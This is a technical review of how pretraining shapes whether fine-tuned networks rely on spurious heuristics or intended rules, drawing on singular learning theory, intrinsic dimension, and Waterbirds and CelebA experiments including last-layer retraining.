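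The factor $\log n$ appears because $n$ examples are too few to distinguish parameter settings whose average losses differ by less than about $1/n$. The settings within that margin of the best one fill a volume of about $n^{-\lambda}$, and the negative logarithm of that volume is $\lambda \log n$.

Many different weight settings in a neural network give the same function, so $\lambda$ varies between solutions and also depends on the data. Classical statistics deals with "regular" models, in which, roughly, every change to the parameters changes the predictions. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) points out that $\lambda$ for these models is half the number of parameters, whatever the solution. If BERT base were regular, every solution would have a $\lambda$ of about 55 million, and complexity could never favor one rule over another.

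### Why a simple wrong rule can win

Suppose that the intended solution fits every training example and the heuristic fits all but $k$ counterexamples, each of which adds $c$ nats to the heuristic's misfit. The intended solution then has the lower free energy when

$$k\,c > (\lambda_{\text{intended}} - \lambda_{\text{heuristic}})\,\log n.$$

In this example with invented numbers, the training set has 10,000 examples, each counterexample reduces the heuristic's advantage by 3 nats, and the intended solution's $\lambda$ is 20 higher than the heuristic's. Since $\log 10{,}000$ is 9.21, the heuristic starts with an advantage of $20 \times 9.21 = 184$ nats. Sixty-one counterexamples reduce that advantage by 183 nats, so the heuristic is still slightly ahead. With sixty-two, the intended solution is ahead. The table adds smaller gaps in $\lambda$ and a larger training set.

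| Gap in $\lambda$ | Heuristic's advantage at $n$ = 10,000 | Counterexamples needed at $n$ = 10,000 | Counterexamples needed at $n$ = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 184 nats | 62 | 77 |
| 2 | 18 nats | 7 | 8 |
| −2 | −18 nats | 0 | 0 |

If the gap is negative, the intended solution is simpler, and the model learns it even without counterexamples. If the gap is positive and there are no counterexamples, more data of the same kind favors the heuristic slightly more, because its advantage grows with $\log n$.

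The number of counterexamples needed barely changes when the dataset grows tenfold, so their share of the data doesn't decide the outcome. If 0.1% of the examples are counterexamples, a set of 10,000 contains 10, which penalize the heuristic by 30 nats, less than its 184-nat advantage. A set of 100,000 contains 100, which penalize it by 300 nats, more than its 230-nat advantage, so the intended solution wins. The MSGS experiments kept the training set at 10,000 sentences, so they don't test this prediction.

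The figure of 3 nats is also a simplification. Counterexamples are so rare that a model following the heuristic with well-calibrated confidence would be nearly certain of the wrong answer on each one. It would lose almost 7 nats per counterexample, which would lower the threshold for a gap of 20 from 62 to 27. So even if the gap in $\lambda$ were measured exactly, the thresholds would be accurate only to within a factor of two or three.

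### Changing which rule wins without counterexamples

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) tested whether $\lambda$ affects which rule a network learns. They trained small transformers, without pretraining, to judge whether a string of parentheses is well formed. One rule, Equal-Count, accepts any string with as many opening as closing parentheses. The other, Nested, also requires every parenthesis to open before it closes. The training data excluded strings on which the rules disagree, such as "))((". Of 100 models, most learned Equal-Count, and average accuracy on these excluded strings was 31%.

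They then estimated how much each training example raises or lowers $\lambda$ at each solution and generated more examples of the types whose effect differed most between solutions. One type is a well-formed string followed by an extra pair of closing parentheses. Both rules reject it, so it isn't a counterexample to either. Adding such strings raised $\lambda$ at the Nested solutions and hardly changed it at the Equal-Count ones. All 100 models trained on the new data learned Equal-Count, and accuracy on the missing strings fell to 0.4%.

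A second set of strings, designed to raise $\lambda$ at Equal-Count, instead lowered it everywhere, and most at Nested. Accuracy on the missing strings rose to 49.7%. With both sets of strings, the models shifted towards the rule whose relative complexity had fallen.

That agreement matters because the free energy describes Bayesian probabilities, while real networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the loss. Wang and Murfet call it a hypothesis that gradient descent finds the solutions that Bayesian statistics favors, and they consider their results evidence for it.

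### How pretraining can enter the formula

Pretraining can't lower the exponent $\lambda$ of a given solution just by making some weight settings more plausible from the start, however much text it uses, if the resulting prior $\varphi(w)$ is smooth and positive everywhere. Such a prior multiplies the volume near the solution by a roughly constant factor and doesn't change $\lambda$, which Lau and colleagues define without any prior.

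A prior can add a term to the free energy that doesn't grow with $n$. Theoretical analyses neglect this term because $\log n$ eventually outgrows it, but $\log n$ is only 9.2 at ten thousand examples and 13.8 at a million. A fixed term of a few hundred nats can decide the outcome for any fine-tuning set of realistic size.

The simplest such prior is a Gaussian centered on the pretrained weights $w_0$. It adds a cost for moving away from them:

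$$F_n \approx nL + \lambda \log n + \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w_0\rVert^2$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets how heavily distance is penalized. Lau and colleagues center the same squared-distance term on a trained solution to keep their sampling procedure near it. If we instead center it on the pretrained weights, a "cheaper" solution is one that lies closer to where fine-tuning starts.

Pretraining helps only if it leaves the network nearer to the intended solution than to the heuristic. In the invented example, suppose that $\gamma$ is 1, and that the squared distance from the pretrained weights is 100 to the intended solution and 400 to the heuristic. The distance terms are then 50 and 200 nats, which cuts the heuristic's advantage from 184 nats to 34 and the number of counterexamples needed from 62 to 12. If the distances were swapped, the heuristic's advantage would rise to 334 nats, and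 112 counterexamples would be needed.

### The free energy around a checkpoint

Munn and Wei (2025), in *A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints*, use a hard limit in place of a gradual cost. They take a checkpoint, meaning a saved copy of the pretrained weights, and count only the weight settings within a fixed distance of it. Their downstream free energy for a new task with $m$ examples is

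$$\bar F(B) = -\log \int_{B} e^{-mK(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw \;\approx\; mK(w^{1}) + \lambda \log m,$$

where $B$ is the neighborhood of the checkpoint, $K$ is the expected loss on the new task above the lowest possible, and $w^1$ is the best setting inside $B$. A low value means that many settings near the checkpoint do well on the new task. A solution outside $B$ doesn't count at all, however simple it is. Pretraining can thus change the $\lambda$ that matters in fine-tuning, because it decides which solutions are within reach.

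Calculating the downstream free energy requires data from the new task, which developers usually lack during pretraining. Munn and Wei therefore prove that a similar free energy, calculated on the pretraining data, sets an upper limit on it. The proof requires the pretraining data to cover whatever occurs in the new task. If the pretraining data contain only horses and the new task contains only cars, the limit is infinite and therefore uninformative.

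Their experiments use the pretraining version. They trained ResNet-18 on 64 classes of small photographs, varying the learning rate, batch size and momentum (how much of the previous update carries over to the next). They then fine-tuned each network on 20 new classes, and separately on small tasks with five classes and five images per class. The table gives the correlation between accuracy on the new classes and three quantities measured after pretraining.

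| Measured after pretraining | All 20 new classes | Five images per class |
|---|---|---|
| Free energy | −0.82 | −0.89 |
| Geometric complexity | −0.77 | −0.44 |
| Neural collapse | −0.63 | −0.19 |

Free energy predicted accuracy better than two other measures, which capture how simple or how tightly grouped a network's internal representations are. The margin was wide when there were few images. Munn and Wei report similar results on another image collection and another architecture.

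None of these tests involved a spurious feature. The test images came from the same source as the fine-tuning images, so a network that recognized ships by the water around them would have scored well. A low free energy shows that good solutions to the task are plentiful near the checkpoint, but some or all of them could be heuristics. To predict which rule the network will adopt, one would have to calculate the free energy separately for the heuristic and intended solutions near the checkpoint.

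### Priors learned from pretraining

In *Pre-Train Your Loss*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) built a prior and trained with it, rather than using the prior to analyze fine-tuning. They argue that an ordinary pretrained starting point carries little information, because a good optimizer should end up in the same place wherever it starts, unless several minima have the same training loss. That exception applies when a heuristic and the intended solution fit the training data almost equally well.

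They fitted a Gaussian to the weights that ResNet-50 passed through late in pretraining. The Gaussian is wide in directions where the weights could vary without harm and narrow elsewhere. Because the new task differs from the old one, they widened the Gaussian further before using it as the prior for fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, moving the weights along the Gaussian's five widest directions raised the test loss much less than moving them in random directions. So the weights could mostly vary in the same directions without harm in the new task as well.

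The learned prior helped most when the fine-tuning set was of intermediate size. The benefit shrank once there was plenty of data, as expected of a term that doesn't grow with $n$. The prior also raised accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, a second test set with the same classes. Networks consistently do worse on this set, but its harder images don't specifically test reliance on a known heuristic.

Later work found smaller gains. Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2024), in *Transfer Learning with Informative Priors*, reran the comparison with settings tuned separately for each method. With 1,000 labeled CIFAR-10 images, ordinary fine-tuning reached 78% to 82% accuracy, compared with 64% in the original paper. Across five datasets, with between 5 and 300 images per class, the learned priors gave no real gain on two, 1.5 to 3 points on two others and more than 8 points on one. A Gaussian of equal width in every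 direction did about as well as the learned shape. The squared distance in the formula above is therefore a reasonable first approximation, at least for accuracy.

Ordinary fine-tuning usually includes weight decay, which amounts to a prior centered on zero. Harvey and colleagues note that the pretrained weights then affect the result only as a starting point. The free energy under that prior, calculated over all possible weights, would be the same with or without pretraining. If pretraining still changes which rule the model adopts, it must be because gradient descent stays near its starting point or doesn't cross certain barriers. A Gaussian prior centered on the pretrained weights stands in for this behavior but doesn't explain it.

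### A network simple enough to calculate the cost

In one very simple network, the cost that gradient descent attaches to each feature follows exactly from the mathematics. Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, study a network that predicts a number as a weighted sum of its inputs, where each coefficient $\beta_i$ is the product of two trainable weights. Many combinations of coefficients can fit a small training set. When the two weights behind each coefficient start out nearly equal in size, gradient descent picks the combination with the lowest total cost, and the cost of each coefficient depends on what pretraining left behind:

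| State of the feature after pretraining | Cost of the coefficient $\beta_i$ in fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Not in use | $\lvert\beta_i\rvert$ |
| In use, with the same sign as $\beta_i$ | 0 |
| In use, with the opposite sign | $2\lvert\beta_i\rvert$ |

An inherited feature with the right sign is free, whatever its size was before. This reduces the amount of data the network needs. Suppose that the new task depends on $s$ of $d$ possible features, that $m$ of these are missing after pretraining or have the wrong sign, and that pretraining also left $f_0$ irrelevant features in use. Without noise in the labels, the number of examples that suffices is proportional to about

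$$s + f_0 + m\log d.$$

With a million possible features and 20 relevant ones, this comes to 296 without pretraining. If pretraining supplies 15 of the 20, it falls to 89. Fifty irrelevant features left over from pretraining would raise that to 139.

Pretraining can make an irrelevant feature easy to use in the same way as a relevant one. When the labels contain noise, Declèves and colleagues can guarantee only that fine-tuning adds no new irrelevant features, and more data doesn't generally remove those inherited from pretraining. Their inputs are independent of each other, so an irrelevant feature correlates with the label only by chance. A spurious feature, by contrast, predicts most of the labels, so it would presumably be even harder to remove.

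Whether fine-tuning favors inherited features depends on the network's initial weights. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) analyze a similar network but reset its predictions to zero before fine-tuning. In one regime, the penalty on a coefficient is its square divided by the size of the pretrained coefficient, so the same coefficient is penalized a quarter as much on a feature that was four times as strong in pretraining. If the weights are very large at the start of pretraining, or the new output layer is very large at the start of fine-tuning, the penalty no longer depends on pretraining. They found the same tendency in real image networks pretrained on 98 classes of photographs and fine-tuned on the remaining two, where larger initial weights led to worse accuracy on the new classes.

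### How many numbers it takes to describe a task

A cruder measure of cost works on full-size language models. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, restricted fine-tuning to a small number $d$ of adjustable values, which a fixed random projection $P$ spreads over all $D$ weights:

$$\theta^{D} = \theta_0^{D} + P(\theta^{d})$$

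Here $\theta_0^D$ is the vector of pretrained weights. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest $d$ that reaches 90% of the score of full fine-tuning. It depends on the starting weights, so it can reflect whether pretraining makes a solution cheaper. The table gives estimates for two paraphrase tasks, MRPC (about 3,700 training pairs) and Quora Question Pairs.

| Model | MRPC | Quora pairs |
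|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa large | 207 | 774 |

RoBERTa large has more than 350 million weights, but adjusting 207 numbers was enough to adapt it to MRPC. The minimum needed is probably lower, since a random projection is unlikely to include the best directions.

Aghajanyan and colleagues then pretrained a RoBERTa base model from scratch and repeated the measurement every 10,000 updates on six tasks, including MNLI. The intrinsic dimension fell steadily on all six, even though pretraining didn't include them. It also fell with model size across many public models, but this comparison is weaker because the models also differ in pretraining method and data. Training a matched series was too expensive.

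Like Munn and Wei's measure, intrinsic dimension scores a whole task and ignores how the model solves it. On the Quora pairs, 90% of BERT base's score is about 82%. The BERT without pretraining that Tu and colleagues trained reached 83% there but did badly on PAWS, so a model can pass the 90% mark without learning to handle counterexamples. The fall in intrinsic dimension shows that pretraining lets fine-tuning reach some adequate solution in fewer dimensions, but that solution could be the heuristic. A more informative experiment would measure the dimension twice from the same checkpoint, once with labels that follow the heuristic and once with labels that follow the intended rule on examples where the two disagree.

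### What the account predicts

In the free-energy account, pretraining reduces the intended solution's disadvantage through its distance from the starting weights or through $\lambda$ near the checkpoint. This predicts that more pretraining reduces the number of counterexamples needed, as it did on MSGS, and that the number can reach zero, as it did for some of Lovering and colleagues' feature pairs.

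Free energy is closely related to the description lengths in their extractability measure. By the chain rule of probability, the free energy of a set of labels equals the sum of the log losses from predicting each label given the ones before it. A description length sums nearly the same losses, block by block. If each description length approximates a free energy, the threshold should depend on the difference between the two lengths, whereas the published correlations use their ratio.

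In the synthetic task, detecting whether the first and last numbers match took about 397,000 bits (275,000 nats) more than detecting a 2. At 3 nats per counterexample, the network would need roughly 92,000 counterexamples to offset that difference, nearly half of the 200,000 sequences. This fits the network's continued reliance on the 2 in the experiment.

### Speed of learning as a rival explanation

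Most of these observations also follow from a simpler account, in which a network relies on whatever feature it learns first. Gradient descent reduces the loss fastest through the easiest feature. Once that feature fits nearly all the examples, little loss remains for learning other features. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a version of this for a task in which the right answer depends on a nonlinear combination of inputs and a spurious feature is easier to learn. The spurious feature competes with the intended one during training and eventually suppresses it. When the spurious correlation is as strong as possible, the spurious feature always dominates.

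In this account, pretraining gives the intended feature a head start. More pretraining therefore reduces the number of counterexamples needed, and a more extractable heuristic increases it, as the free energy also predicts. The account also explains why BERT learns from MNLI's counterexamples late in fine-tuning, which the free energy can't explain because it doesn't include training time.

Variation between runs is also easier to explain by the path of training than by free energy. If free energy decided the outcome, a gap of 10 nats would make one solution about 22,000 times as probable as the other, and nearly all runs would reach it. Yet the 100 copies of BERT that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned differed widely in how far they followed the overlap rule. The two solutions could be nearly tied, but with several hundred counterexamples each contributing a few nats, that would be a coincidence.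 More likely, the order of the examples sends a run into one basin or the other, and it stays there. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* found that the loss stayed low on a straight line between two heuristic models but usually rose between a heuristic model and a generalizing one.

Other evidence does favor an explanation based on volume. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) trained an image network on data in which several cues, including color and shape, predicted the label equally well. The network kept using shape when training began close to a shape-based solution, but drifted towards color as the starting point moved further away. Color-based solutions therefore seem to fill more of the space around the others. The order of the cues by abundance of solutions also matched the order in which networks preferred them.

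*Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022) found something similar in BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned to answer questions. Models that used the preferred shortcuts, such as the position of the answer, tended to lie in flatter and deeper parts of the loss surface. But the paper compared shortcuts only with each other and judged flatness from plots along two random directions, a much rougher measure than an estimate of $\lambda$.

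### The missing measurement

No study seems to have measured $\lambda$ for a spurious and an intended solution reached from the same pretrained weights. Wang and Murfet come closest, but their networks were not pretrained. Munn and Wei started from pretrained networks but had no competing rules. The claim that pretraining lowers the relative complexity of the intended solution therefore fits the evidence but remains a hypothesis.

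The measurement looks feasible. The estimator that Lau and colleagues developed adds random noise to a trained network's weights while a restoring force holds them near the solution, and records how much the loss rises on average:

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{n}{\log n}\left(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\right)$$

They tested it on networks with up to 100 million parameters, about the size of BERT base. The 100 fine-tuned BERT models would be suitable subjects because they share pretrained weights and training data but differ in the rule they follow. A full test would also need models fine-tuned from checkpoints with less pretraining, to see whether the gap in $\lambda$ closes as pretraining continues. It would also have to record each solution's distance from its checkpoint, because $\lambda$ does not measure it.

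The value could still mislead, because $\lambda$ is defined in the limit of ever smaller differences in loss. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) gives the example of a one-weight loss $c^2w^2 + w^4$, where $c$ is small. Very close to the minimum the first term dominates and $\lambda$ is 1/2, but further out the second term dominates and the effective $\lambda$ is 1/4. With $c = 0.1$, the two terms are equal at a loss of about 0.0002, a difference that takes roughly 5,000 examples to detect. A solution can therefore be effectively simple when a model is fine-tuned on a thousand examples and complex when it is fine-tuned on a million, so the relevant $\lambda$ is the one at the scale of the actual fine-tuning set.

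## What pretraining data do for image classifiers

If pretraining makes the intended feature easier to use, a classifier pretrained on more images should need fewer counterexamples to stop relying on a spurious feature. Image classification is a good test of this because the same network is often available pretrained on several photo collections. Most of the evidence comes from Waterbirds, whose rarest group, waterbirds on land, has only 56 training images.

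### Networks pretrained on more images

ImageNet-1K, the usual version of ImageNet, has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. ImageNet-21K has around ten times as many photographs, in almost 22,000 classes. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, Ghosal and Li (2023) applied standard fine-tuning on Waterbirds to twelve kinds of network pretrained on each version. The table gives worst-group accuracy for the largest network in each of four families.

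| Network | Type | ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-21K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Base | Transformer | 61.7% | 87.5% |
| DeiT-III-Base | Transformer | 69.6% | 82.5% |
| BiT-R50x3 | Convolutional | 60.3% | 80.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Convolutional | 66.1% | 76.7% |

Pretraining on the larger collection raised worst-group accuracy in all twelve comparisons, by 6 to 28 points. These networks all classified every training image correctly, so they differed in how well their handling of the counterexamples carried over to new birds. Networks without any pretraining also fitted the whole training set but did very badly on the test images.

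Ghosal and Li attribute the gain to better generalization from the counterexamples, as Tu and colleagues did for BERT. When Ghosal and Li deleted waterbirds on land from the training set, worst-group accuracy fell for both networks they tried. With 90% of those images gone, the convolutional network performed close to chance, while the transformer did somewhat better. The time course of training also resembled BERT's. Average training loss reached almost zero after 20 epochs, but the loss on counterexamples took 40, and accuracy on the rare groups kept rising until epoch 50.

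Ghosal and Li also concluded that transformers resist spurious features better than convolutional networks do. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues trained 78 models on Waterbirds and found no such difference (*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, 2022). Their best convolutional network, a large ConvNeXt pretrained on ImageNet-21K, reached 88.9%, compared with 89.3% for the best transformer in Ghosal and Li's experiments. Across architectures, networks with higher ordinary accuracy tended to do better on the worst group.

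Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, extended the comparison to much larger collections, including SWAG, which has 3.6 billion public Instagram pictures labelled with their hashtags. They also tested networks from CLIP, a method that trains an image network and a text network together so that a picture and its caption get similar representations. The table shows worst-group accuracy for one transformer, ViT-B, after ordinary fine-tuning. In the table, NICO++ has photographs of 60 kinds of object in six settings, with some combinations of object and setting missing from the training set, and CheXpert has chest X-rays.

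| Pretraining data | Images | Waterbirds | NICO++ | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 1.2 million | 51.2% | 20.0% | 40.4% |
| ImageNet-21K | 14 million | 69.9% | 48.0% | 47.5% |
| SWAG | 3.6 billion | 82.7% | 50.0% | 48.7% |
| CLIP, OpenAI's data | 400 million | 40.4% | 33.3% | 42.2% |
| CLIP, LAION-2B | 2.3 billion | 39.6% | 33.3% | 49.2% |

When models were pretrained to predict labels or hashtags, using more images almost always improved results on Waterbirds and NICO++. The gains were smaller on the X-rays, and a ResNet-50 dropped from 59.2% to 51.4% when it was pretrained on ImageNet-21K instead of ImageNet-1K. This is presumably because networks learn little about lungs from everyday photographs.

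More pretraining images don't guarantee a better score on Waterbirds. Both CLIP networks in the table saw hundreds of times as many images as the ImageNet-1K network and scored lower. They differ from the other three networks in their images, training signal and training method, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these lowered the score.

### Retraining the last layer

A classifier can fail on waterbirds on land because it never learned what a waterbird looks like, or because it learned this and gave it too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found a simple way to tell these apart. The last layer of an image network computes a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers extract, so one can replace it without touching the features:

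1. Fine-tune the whole network on the biased data in the ordinary way.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze everything before it.
3. Fit a new last layer on a small set of held-out images in which every group is equally common.

The improvement from the first step to the third measures how much of the failure came from weighting. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, where few blond people are men. The method also worked on BERT, though less well. Worst-group accuracy on MNLI, with groups defined by whether the hypothesis contains a negation, rose from 65.9% to 74.7%.

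The trade-off is lower ordinary accuracy, which fell from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds. This drop is expected because a background that matches the bird 95% of the time helps classify images from the same source.

Kirichenko and colleagues also varied how often the background matched the bird in training. They tested each network on ordinary Waterbirds images and on the same birds on a plain grey background.

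| Training images with a matching background | Worst group, ordinary images | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

In the last row, the training set had no counterexamples, but on images without a background the network still recognized the birds about as well as one trained on balanced data. Its predictions followed the background instead of the bird whenever a background was present.

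Izmailov and colleagues tested group DRO, a method designed to resist spurious features by minimizing the highest group loss instead of the average loss. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 90.6%, against 68.8% for ordinary training. After last-layer retraining, worst-group accuracy was 90.0% for group DRO and 91.1% for ordinary training, so group DRO had learned better last-layer weights for much the same features.

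#### Where the features came from

These Waterbirds networks all started from ImageNet weights, so they might have learned to recognize birds before fine-tuning. To check, Izmailov and colleagues skipped fine-tuning and fitted a new last layer, on balanced images, directly to the pretrained features. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-1K reached 88.2%, compared with 92.9% when they fine-tuned it first. The large ConvNeXt pretrained on ImageNet-21K reached 94.0% without fine-tuning and 94.3% with it, so fine-tuning on Waterbirds added almost nothing to its ability to recognize birds. Fine-tuning added more on CelebA, but the best network without it still reached 88.3%, compared with 92.2% for the best fine-tuned one.

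Ghosal and Li had drawn the opposite conclusion from a similar experiment. They froze a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21K, trained only a new last layer, and got 68.3% accuracy on the worst group, 21 points lower than with full fine-tuning. They inferred that strong pretrained features are not what makes such models robust. But they fitted the last layer to the biased training images. Given Izmailov and colleagues' figures, the low score more likely reflects those images than a lack of bird features.

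Retraining the last layer also helps explain the results for ImageNet-21K and SWAG. After Yang and colleagues retrained the last layer of the three ViT-B networks on balanced data, their Waterbirds scores were 80.4% (ImageNet-1K), 87.2% (ImageNet-21K) and 87.5% (SWAG). This removed almost all of SWAG's earlier 13-point lead over ImageNet-21K. So the two networks had about equally good bird features, but the one with more pretraining put more weight on them after training on the same biased images. The extractability results would lead us to expect this, although nobody measured extractability here.

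#### What retraining can't recover

Retraining the last layer depends on the earlier layers having kept the intended feature separate from the spurious one. Kirichenko and colleagues built images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder object, which determined the label, in the bottom half. They trained a small network on these images without pretraining. When the digit always agreed with the label, the network scored 0% on images where the two disagreed. Retraining the last layer recovered the bottom half if it showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but worked much less well for cars and trucks. If 1% of the training images were counterexamples, retraining worked for all three.

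Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on images of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions in their dataset have a colored patch next to them, but none of the malignant ones do. Retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64% to 86%, but lowered accuracy on benign lesions without a patch from 94% to 78%. Some of the network's units responded to the lesion when it appeared alone and to the patch when there was one, and changing the last layer's weights cannot separate these two responses. Le and colleagues identified these units from maps of which image regions activate them, and they acknowledge that such maps may be inaccurate.

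Useful information can also be lost before the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, fitted the new classifier to features selected from all layers and got significantly higher worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

Yang and colleagues found that rebalancing the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 8.1 points on datasets where the main problem was a spurious correlation. On datasets whose test sets contained settings missing from training, it lowered worst-group accuracy by 0.4 points.

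### The case that pretraining can't fix biased data

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) argue in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* that, as a rule of thumb, pretraining helps a model with inputs unlike anything in its fine-tuning data but not with biases in that data. This seems to clash with the Waterbirds results.

They start from a classifier simple enough to analyze. It multiplies an input $x$ by weights $w$, and training minimizes the logistic loss over examples with labels $y$ of 1 or −1:

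$$L(w) = \sum_{(x,y)} \log\left(1 + e^{-y\,w^\top x}\right)$$

The gradient for each example is a multiple of $x$, so gradient descent can only move $w$ in directions along which the training inputs vary. Call the space of those directions $W$. Whatever the starting weights $w_{\text{init}}$ contain outside $W$ stays there untouched, and training ends at

$$\hat w = w^* + \text{proj}_{W^\perp}\, w_{\text{init}}.$$

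The term $w^*$ depends only on the training data. Pretraining affects only the second term, which has no effect on any input inside $W$.

Suppose a classifier distinguishes cats from dogs using the animal's shape, whether the photograph is indoors, and how dark it is outside. In the training photographs, 90% of the cats are indoors, 90% of the dogs are outdoors, and it is always daytime, so the darkness input is always zero. After training, the weights on shape and setting don't depend on their starting values, so the classifier will rely on the setting with or without pretraining. The weight on darkness never changes during training, so the classifier's behavior at night depends on pretraining.

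The theorem requires the loss to have a minimum, and the loss has none if some choice of weights gets every training example right. Real networks usually do get every training image right, and they change their features as they learn. The theorem therefore doesn't prove anything about real networks, though it suggests what to look for in them.

#### The experiments

Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured effective robustness, which corrects for the tendency of models that are more accurate on an ordinary test set to be more accurate on altered ones too. Among models trained from scratch, accuracy on an altered test set rises in a nearly straight line with accuracy on the ordinary one (after rescaling both). A pretrained model's effective robustness is how far its accuracy on the altered set lies above that line. If the line predicts 40% and the model scores 50%, its effective robustness is 10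 points.

They fine-tuned two pretrained versions of a transformer, one of them from CLIP, on altered copies of ImageNet.

| Change | Are the test images a kind that training could have included? | Effective robustness from pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the training images carry a color tint that marks their class; test tints are random | Yes | Close to zero |
| Some classes are rare in training and common in the test | Yes | Close to zero |
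| Test images have random tints; training images have none | No | Substantial |
| Test images are upside down | No | Substantial |

The same pattern appeared with natural changes in the data, in a comparison of 55 pretrained models with 78 that other researchers had trained from scratch. On ImageNet-V2, a second collection of photographs similar to the original ImageNet, no pretrained model had an effective robustness above 1.8 points, even though the largest had a billion parameters and was trained on two billion captioned images. On ImageNet Sketch, which has drawings of the same classes, several pretrained models had large gains.

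They then used a classifier to pick out the drawings that could pass for ordinary ImageNet pictures, and on those the gain from pretraining nearly vanished. Only 162 of about 51,000 drawings qualified, so this is weak evidence by itself. A similar split of paintings and cartoons, with 588 images in the smaller group, gave the same result, as did a reweighting that made the two groups equally difficult.

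One study combined pretraining with last-layer retraining on satellite photographs, where a model has to handle both later years and rare regions. The two methods corrected largely different mistakes, and together they corrected most of the mistakes that either one corrected alone.

#### Sixty-four pictures of women

If pretraining handles unfamiliar inputs and the fine-tuning data only has to be unbiased, a very small fine-tuning dataset might be enough. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on hair-color classification in CelebA, where 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond. They fine-tuned a CLIP network on the full training set of about 163,000 portraits, and it had very little effective robustness over networks trained from scratch.

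They then took 32 portraits of women and used an image editor to make a copy of each with the opposite hair color, changing nothing else. In these 64 images, only hair color predicts the label. The same CLIP network, fine-tuned on them alone, had high accuracy and high effective robustness. It also did better on men than expected from networks trained from scratch on such data, although it had seen no men in fine-tuning. Networks without pretraining also became robust on the edited data, but needed far more images to reach comparable accuracy.

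A simpler version, with equal numbers of blond and non-blond women and no editing, also worked, though less well. So most of the benefit came from removing the correlation.

### Few counterexamples and familiar birds

Ghosal and Li, like Yang and colleagues, report worst-group accuracy, while Cohen-Wang and colleagues report effective robustness, the improvement left after subtracting what any model with higher ordinary accuracy would show. A pretrained network can gain 20 points on waterbirds on land and have no effective robustness if a from-scratch network of equal ordinary accuracy would have gained them too.

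That explains part of the disagreement but probably not all of it. In Ghosal and Li's experiments, a Swin-Small pretrained on ImageNet-1K averaged 93.1% on the Waterbirds test images and scored 62.5% on the worst group. The smaller Swin-Tiny, pretrained on ImageNet-21K, averaged 93.9% and scored 78.5%. The worst-group scores differ by 16 points and the averages by less than one, so the extra pretraining helped specifically on the counterexamples.

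The number of counterexamples in the training data seems to matter more. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found one exception to their rule among the tinted images. The pretrained models showed some effective robustness when 90% of the training images, instead of half, carried the tint for their class. They suggest that with so few randomly tinted images, the task becomes close to one where such images are missing from training, and pretraining helps the model extrapolate from the few it has. They interpret Tu and colleagues' results on HANS the same way.

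ImageNet has about 1,300 images per class, so these two settings leave roughly 130 and 650 images per class with a random tint. Waterbirds has 56 waterbirds on land, and CelebA has 1,387 blond men. Pretraining data helped a lot with 56 images, somewhat with 130, and hardly at all with 650 or 1,387. These four points come from three quite different tasks, and only some measure effective robustness, so the ordering is suggestive at best. Results from Izmailov and colleagues also hint at this pattern. A randomly initialized ResNet-50 fell far behind pretrained ones on Waterbirds, which has 4,795 training images, but the gap was much smaller on CelebA.

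The logic also fits the theorem, if we allow for small samples. A new photograph of a duck in a forest is a kind of image that the Waterbirds training set could have contained. But 56 examples are too few to show much of how ducks in forests vary, and a network can memorize all of them, so its starting weights largely determine how it classifies the next one. As counterexamples accumulate, the data determine more of the network's behavior. The free-energy account predicts the same thing, because its pretraining term stays fixed while the penalty for ignoring counterexamples grows.

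Pretraining should have the most influence when the training data contain no counterexamples, but it won't necessarily favor the intended feature. RoBERTa favored the intended feature on some MSGS tasks, while the ResNet-50 that Kirichenko and colleagues trained without counterexamples had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4%. A classifier that used only the background would score 0%, and random guessing would score about 50%.

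A second possibility is that the test images weren't new to the pretrained networks. Izmailov and colleagues note that many of the bird species in Waterbirds are classes in ImageNet-21K, and they advise against using Waterbirds to judge how well a method learns features. A network that can already tell a gull from a warbler needs the background less. This would explain why pretraining on ImageNet-21K helps so much on Waterbirds and so little on X-rays.

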